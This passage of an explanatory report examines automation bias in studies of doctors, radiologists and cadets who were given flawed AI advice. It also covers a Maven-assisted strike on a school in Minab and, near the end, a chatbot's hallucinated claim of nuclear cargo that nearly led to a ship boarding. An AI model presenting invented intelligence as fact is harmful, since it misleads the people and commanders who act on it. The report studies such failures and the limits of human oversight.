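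Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants got 53% of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing between two options, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. A better measure is the share of changes that corrected a wrong answer. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about half for those with the least background in AI to nearly 70% for those with the most. Participants also followed a well-tested human analyst slightly more often than a well-tested AI, which suggests that some apparent automation bias is ordinary deference to advice.

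Armed forces already use decision-support systems, such as the US military's Maven, to speed up targeting, but few experiments have tested military personnel. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, a careful participant could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

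The cadets also responded more than the public did to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed 8.5% of their answers when told it had "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6% when told it was still being tested, while the public changed 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the experiment set the advice to be right or wrong regardless of the description, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. Relying on such a label in the field would help only if it were true.

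West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, which may explain their better results, but the study cannot show this because nobody assigned the teaching at random. The cadets had also chosen a military career, took the survey three years after the public did, and were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. They were answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, which poorly reproduces the minute of panic a missile crew can face.

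### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Medical experiments have found much stronger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

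The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done unaided. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. In some scans the software wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

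| Reader's experience | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Same scans rated clear, false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Great | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both studies, but in the mammography study even the most experienced radiologists graded more than half of the images incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. False alarms did not sway the most experienced readers of brain scans, but each group had only three readers, so this could be chance. The difference may also arise because a mark on an artery is easier to check than a BI-RADS grade, since the mark shows the reader one place to look while the grade sums up a judgement about the whole image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a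 review of medical education, reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, because the "AI" was simulated. Its suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test images. This high error rate could make the result look worse than it would be in practice, since a good product would mislead its users less often, but it also gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. As a system improves, its users may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors it still makes.

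Whether advice does more good than harm depends on how often it is wrong. Let R be a reader's accuracy with right advice, W the accuracy with wrong advice and U the accuracy unaided. If a share e of the advice is wrong, the reader's average accuracy is

(1 − e) × R + e × W,

which falls below U once e exceeds (R − U) ÷ (R − W). Suppose that inexperienced radiologists would grade 70% of mammograms correctly without help. With R at 80% and W at 20%, as in the experiment, the advice makes them worse if more than one suggestion in six is wrong. The calculation assumes that their trust stays the same as the error rate changes, which the 2016 review gives some reason to doubt.

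### Doctors and chatbots

A language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, which may make the error harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Assessors scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

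The doctors who received the planted errors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 20. Both groups received the same advice on the other three cases. If they did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

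This trial did not compare flawed advice with no advice, so it does not show that doctors would do better without ChatGPT. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline without advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made their decisions significantly less accurate than those made without advice.

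Counting the doctors who agree with a wrong suggestion can exaggerate automation bias, because some would have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every conversation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 39% if it was hidden.

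By this measure, the assistant's influence accounts for about 17 of the 56 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear from the study whether the assistant misled anyone. Overall, doctors who could see the suggestions did better, including a correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% for those who could not. The cases were deliberately hard, the unaided doctors could not look anything up, and the research team had ties to the assistant's maker.

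### Good advice that people reject

Rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can do as much damage as accepting bad advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a trial with 50 US doctors, half of whom could use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who used ordinary references. The doctors who had the model therefore missed most of the improvement it could have provided.

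A later trial with 58 doctors in Pakistan found a much larger benefit. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that doctors with a language model scored 71%, compared with 43% for those without. Both groups had been trained to use AI, so the trial measured the effect of access to the model, although the paper presents the result as a case for training. The unaided doctors also scored far lower than those in the US trial, which left more room for improvement. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it.

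Doctors would have scored better on these cases by copying the model's answers, but that would be a poor rule for a clinic. The models worked from written summaries that already contained the relevant facts, whereas a real patient's doctor has to find out which facts matter. A doctor who copied every answer would also have repeated all three planted errors in the other Pakistani trial. To use advice better, people have to tell good answers from bad, and general encouragement to trust AI more, or to trust it less, does not teach them how.

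Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that both the cadets and the public rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. The 45% figure is doubtful, because it seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. They describe it as a share of the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and count 1,592 such rounds for the public. But 702 people played five easy rounds each, and four ninths of those rounds came with AI advice. That makes only about 1,560 easy rounds with advice, and the advice must often have agreed with the first answer.

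The same problem would make the rates of following wrong advice too low. It probably would not reverse the difference between the groups, because the public started with fewer right answers and still abandoned more of them.

### Loss of skill

People who rely on software for a long time may also become worse at the task. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. Detecting more adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, lowers the risk of later bowel cancer and death, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*.

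*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of doctors whose clinics had introduced such software. In examinations done without the software, the doctors found an adenoma 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. There is still little evidence on whether doctors lose skill or learn from the software over longer periods.

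Randomised trials suggest that a clinic where the software is always running could still find more adenomas overall, although newer studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the benefit. The loss of skill would matter when the software was unavailable, or when it failed to mark a growth that a more practised doctor would have seen. The second case is an error of omission, and skill loss would make such errors more likely even if doctors stayed attentive.

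### Training, ratings and explanations

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that several measures might reduce automation bias, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how a system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography study did not test these measures, but other experiments have tested similar ones.

A course on AI does not seem to be enough to protect people from wrong advice. All the doctors in the trial with planted errors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Skill in the task itself may protect people more. In both imaging studies, the more experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong advice.

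Better evidence supports showing doctors ratings of the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 trained doctors used ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

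The trial is more convincing than a survey of trust because it measured the quality of decisions. But it tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so its results don't separate their effects. The researchers also chose the errors. Language models sometimes make the same mistake, and a rating based on several of them could then give a wrong answer a green light. A rating helps only as far as it is accurate, and the Air Force's target-recognition software displayed about 90% confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

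Explaining a machine's advice has had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Doctors' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that doctors followed |
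|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find the model's errors. Their figures support this only weakly, because doctors followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with full reasoning, about the same share as with little or no explanation. Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also made its diagnoses slightly more accurate, so doctors who saw the reasoning received better advice. Among cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, but it still showed a benefit in a separate analysis that adjusted statistically for the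 model's accuracy.

Doctors who saw the ranked list accepted most of its wrong first choices and were no more accurate than doctors without AI, even though the list resembles the way doctors are trained to think and might be expected to encourage them to consider alternatives. It seems to have increased their trust without improving their decisions. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found something similar among radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Some residents became more confident without changing their assessment, and the reason they gave most often was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

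One possible remedy is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's, which makes them examine the evidence. The aircraft experiments required this of everyone, and some participants still switched to wrong answers. Those experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so they cannot show whether the requirement made such switches less common. The method might also lead people to reject correct advice more often, because they may be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to. It also takes time, which a Patriot crew with a minute to decide may not have.

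### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, border control or critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.

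The requirement is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Garrigues, another law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The later date probably applies to much of the diagnostic software that doctors use.

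The experiments suggest that Article 14 requires the right safeguards, but that awareness is the weakest of them. The doctors in Pakistan had learned about the limits of language models shortly before planted errors lowered their scores. The power to override a system is also of little use to an overseer who cannot tell when to use it. A provider could do more by adding an accuracy rating for each case and testing, with typical users, whether people then reject more of the wrong outputs and still accept the right ones. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 already goes beyond awareness and generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

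The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover targeting aids like those the aircraft experiments imitate. The nearest equivalent is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding text that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

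## The strike on the school in Minab and the Maven targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding by US military investigators that the missiles were American and the strike was a targeting mistake. US records still treated the school as part of the naval base next door. Officers had planned the day's attacks with the Maven Smart System, decision-support software that uses AI to help find and rank targets. Pentagon policy required people to select every target, and the main dispute is over why none of them noticed the mistake.

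### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with AI, because drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, distinguishes this programme from the Maven Smart System, the software that military staff use and usually call Maven. In 2024 Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources, including satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined such data into a single picture of the battlefield in Iran and proposed how to attack each target, including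 which munitions to use.

To find targets that appear during the fighting, such as vehicles, image-recognition models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. The user then selects a target, and the software compares the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Staff previously had to copy information by hand between eight or nine systems.

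The base in Minab was a different kind of target, one that planners choose in advance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a list of places that nobody may strike, such as schools. A specialist matches each target with a weapon, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for individual units. Maven can speed up several of these steps, and it generates targets partly by cross-referencing the military's own databases.

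For these planned targets, the software's output therefore depends on analysts' earlier records, which are sometimes years old. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once specialists have listed a building as a possible target, it may go without further review until a commander considers striking it.

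Language models are a more recent addition to Maven. Users reach the models through another Palantir product, where they can ask questions in ordinary language, summarise documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections. CSIS cites an unnamed official who credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition.

Nearly all the published evidence of Maven's performance concerns speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran. In *Written Statement for the Record*, which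 does not mention Minab, Stanley (2026) added that they had cut targeting times "from days into seconds" and that the remaining question was how to extend such systems to three million users.

None of these figures measures how often the targets were correct. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence is about time and staff numbers. By those measures, a headquarters that hit 990 correct targets and ten wrong ones in a day would score as well as one that hit 1,000 correct targets.

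### How a school stayed on the target list

In 2013 the school building stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated it from the compound. The New York Times found in satellite images that the watchtowers near the building had been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field marked out and the walls painted blue and pink. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Livingstone (2026) notes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that it was still less than 100 yards from the base.

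The US record was probably correct when analysts made it and became wrong as the site changed. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer dolos, suggests how this could have happened. US databases give an installation one reference number and list separate aim points within it. If analysts had once listed this building as an aim point of the base, it would have kept that status after the fence went up. The essay is guesswork, but it fits The New York Times' report that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, had coded the school building itself as military.

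One analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to a *Los Angeles Times* account summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The note never reached the people who planned the strike. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Repeated reviews can make a record look more reliable without adding any evidence, because the next reader sees that several colleagues have already approved it.

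The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit agency warned in 2020 of long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Some target data that US forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was already 10 or 20 years old. Iran's navy had been a low priority for the DIA, which was more concerned with Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

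Seven-year-old satellite images cannot fully explain the strike. Several reports blame old images, and The Decoder gives their age as seven years, which would date them to about 2019. But a commercial image from 2018 already showed the painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Either the planners' images were older than reported, or someone looked at a picture of a school and accepted its label as a base.

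Later checks could have caught the mistake. When DIA data is old, officers are supposed to compare it with recent images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, on the news site Semafor, that people normally review planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images in detail. But they are most likely to notice it by comparing the images themselves, so the software check was available mainly to people who had already found the problem.

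Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is not known whether Centcom ordered it for Minab.

Commanders may even have had explicit warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) retells a CNN report in which three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets was old and needed re-checking. Cohen's later CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two of the sources as saying that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

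An alert that a record is old is weak evidence that the record is wrong. If most of the Iranian list was years out of date, the alerts would have marked hundreds of genuine bases along with the school, and only a tiny share of them would have pointed to a school. This could explain why commanders ignored the alerts, but it does not excuse the commanders, because a site with an old record should be looked at again whatever the odds that it has changed.

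### The strike and the number of deaths

Accounts differ on when the school was hit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the provincial governor's estimate of about 10.45 a.m. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, cites an injured teacher who put the first missile at about 11.16 and an Iranian newspaper that put it at 11.20. The school had just announced that it was closing because war had begun, and many parents said they had half an hour or less to collect their children. The teacher recalled a second missile less than a minute after the first. A Red Crescent doctor said it hit the area around a prayer room where staff had taken pupils for shelter. Some sources report a third missile.

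Evidence independent of the leaked inquiry indicates that the missiles were American. Just Security, a law and policy journal, identifies the weapon as the Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile. Video shows one hitting the neighbouring base that day, experts matched fragments to Tomahawk parts, and no other country in the war is known to operate Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran and later said that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

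Published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 180. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, while Iranian officials gave higher figures.

| Origin of the count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, quoted by The New York Times in March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen in July | 182 | 168 |
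| Prosecutor of Minab County, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, updated 8 October | At least 157 | 123 |

The last two counts are the best supported. The prosecutor's figure replaced an earlier official toll of 168 and includes 26 teachers, seven parents and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars identified by name all 157 victims it counted and found ages for the children, none older than 13. Its researchers used the prosecutor's list but looked for independent sources for each name. The state media figure of 182 may come from a misunderstanding, since some reports give 168 as the total and others give it as the number of children alone.

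### What officials told Bloomberg about the inquiry

In September 2026 Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the strike so far, based on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. According to the summary in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), the officials described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images, and too much reliance on Maven by some Centcom staff.

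Staff loaded the Minab site, still listed as an IRGC facility, into Maven with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, but it is unclear why.

If this account is right, the mistake was an error of omission, a type of automation bias that the experiments on advice seldom measured. Maven's users could have made it by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the database entry had passed a check, even if the software displayed nothing false about the school. There may have been no such check, and an approval given on that basis would not have verified the entry.

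US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for further confirmation. The Defense Department teams that work to reduce civilian harm had also shrunk by about 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's own team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

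Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. Palantir's response does not address the officials' complaint that users misunderstood what Maven checked. It would answer a claim that Maven corrupted or invented the record, but nobody seems to have made that claim. Who was to blame for the misunderstanding depends on what Palantir told users in its training, manuals and screens, none of which are public.

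After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. Their addition suggests that such checks were feasible before the war, but it is not an admission of fault.

The new features will help only if people keep checking the records themselves. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of bad records and the software catches 60%. If their misses are independent, 8% of bad records get past both (0.2 × 0.4). If the reviewers stop checking because the software now does it, 40% get through, twice as many as before Palantir added the features.

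### Old records, trust in software, or haste

Albergotti argued in Semafor in March that people and their databases were to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to enter it in the database. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials briefed on the military inquiry similarly told The New York Times that human error was a likely cause and new technology an unlikely one.

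A 1999 airstrike that involved no AI supports their view. During the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin.

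The argument explains very well how the wrong entry arose, but less well why it was not corrected before the missiles were launched. In Belgrade, planners assumed that another agency had checked the target, and in Minab some staff seem to have relied on software in the same way. The Semafor article appeared six months before Bloomberg's account, so its sources were not responding to the later claim about what Maven's users expected. Even if software could have found the school, that does not settle whether trust in software stopped people from looking for it.

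The evidence that users relied too heavily on Maven is weaker than the evidence that the Minab entry was wrong. Satellite images spanning several years and reports from several news organisations confirm the error in the entry. The claim about Maven's users comes from unnamed officials who spoke to one organisation, and there is no indication of how many users held the false belief or whether any of them handled the Minab entry. The officials may also have had an interest in blaming software instead of commanders.

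The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are also hard to reconcile. CNN's sources said commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence, while Bloomberg's said staff wrongly expected the software to produce such alerts. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program from Maven, or if commanders saw them and junior staff did not. But if Maven displayed the alerts, its users had good reason to expect them, and the failure lay mostly with the people who overrode them. The inquiry's report could presumably settle this point, which affects how much blame belongs to the software's design.

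The evidence for haste is stronger, because both accounts describe it. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack. In the preceding weeks, officials reportedly added hundreds of new locations to the lists of potential targets, according to *Old intelligence and AI?*, an article from *The Independent* reposted by Newswav. All of these locations also needed review.

Striking more targets each day leads to more mistakes each day, even if each target is as likely to be correct as before. CSIS estimates that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what US forces could manage without Maven. Suppose that one entry in 1,000 is a school or hospital that analysts have recorded as a base. Forces would strike one about every ten days at 100 strikes a day, but about one a day at 1,000. The slower pace would leave some chance of discovering the weakness before it did much harm. Hurried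 reviewers would also miss more of the wrong entries.

Even so, the military could probably have checked the list again. If each target took one analyst an hour, which is only a guess, 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or about 21 analysts working around the clock for two days. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency together have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands. They had other work, but the target list had existed long before the war. The one remaining member of Centcom's civilian-harm team would have needed 125 eight-hour days to check it alone.

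Whether more checking was feasible also matters legally, because armed forces must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that US forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and that their recklessness "went beyond mere negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and a senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians.

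The evidence suggests that a neglected database caused the mistake and that nobody caught it mainly because commanders were acting in haste. Maven's clearest contribution was to make that haste possible. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. The military could have used the time Maven saved to examine each target more closely, but in February it seems to have used much of it to strike more targets. Over-reliance on the software is another plausible cause, but the public evidence is not yet enough to confirm it.

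Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, has made both criticisms. In March he told Semafor that people might come to depend too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review. He later told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. Such jobs had been hard to fill as early as 2017.

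### What Claude did

Claude, Anthropic's language model, was the only advanced model of its kind available in Maven at the time of the strike, because Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Shortly before the war, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful use", wanting to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Angelo (2026) reported in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* that the US military still used Claude in the Iran strikes.

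Reports conflict on Claude's role. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes the narrower task of scanning and summarising documents. Defense One calls Claude an add-on that helps the user operate Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. It cites as evidence that Maven could already combine data and assess bomb damage before language models existed.

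Some of this disagreement may be about what "suggested" means. Software that summarises files on 1,000 existing targets, or helps to rank them, could be said to have "suggested" them, although people had chosen them years earlier. Defense One's evidence also does not fully support its conclusion. Maven could work without Claude in 2024, but that does not show how officers used Claude in 2026. One official attributed a fivefold gain in speed to language models, which would be surprising if they were only a convenient way to operate the system.

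None of these accounts traces the Minab entry to Claude. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that, contrary to early coverage, a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target. That is likely, because the false label predates any Pentagon use of Claude by years. Officers may have asked Claude to summarise the file on the base and received a fluent summary of outdated information, but nobody has reported this.

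Anthropic's restrictions would probably have made no difference. They prohibited weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and people were involved at every stage of the Minab strike.

### The unreleased report and the response in Congress

An officer from outside Centcom led the inquiry and submitted a first version of the report to Centcom in April. On 19 May Centcom's commander, Adm. Brad Cooper, told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported renewed calls for the report's publication. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been almost complete for months. In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense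 Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not be released before the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). There has been no sign of its release since.

The secrecy may have made a similar mistake more likely. Cohen's sources said Centcom shared the inquiry's interview findings with only a handful of officers, although commanders who were still bombing Iran could have used them. They also said the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of its standard damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the intelligence about a strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace this stage, and that it took so long because the failures went back years.

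On 16 September, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-assisted targeting under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing was apparently the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics centre and a governance institute. The Minab strike supports their warning. Lawyers, planners, reviewers and commanders took part in the targeting process, and a person could have stopped the strike at any stage, but they worked from the same false record.

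Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports on a bill that, for five years after it became law, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. The bill exempts missile defence, where there may be no time for such a check, as with Patriot.

This rule probably would not have saved the school. Analysts had put the building on the list long before Maven recommended it, so a commander could have argued that the target was not AI-generated. If the rule did apply, the obvious source to check was the DIA's database, which people maintain by hand and which listed the school as a military site. A rule that required recent evidence from outside the target database, such as a new satellite image or a search of public maps, would have been more likely to prevent the strike, whether the target came from a person or from software.

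## The chatbot report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship

In the Minab strike, software passed on a false record that was older than the software itself, but in another incident in the same war, an AI tool produced the false information. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes how US forces prepared in the spring to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had based the report on a chatbot's answer, which was a hallucination (a false statement that a language model presents as fact).

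The story relies on four people whom CNN did not name. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters linked to the report, did not respond to CNN's questions. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had commented officially by 21 September, according to the World Socialist Web Site's strongly partisan *US military AI hallucination “almost started a war” with China* (2026).

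### From the manifest to the boarding party

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other transmissions, and identified the cargo as nuclear components. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up in the usual format for such reports, and other parts of the military received it.

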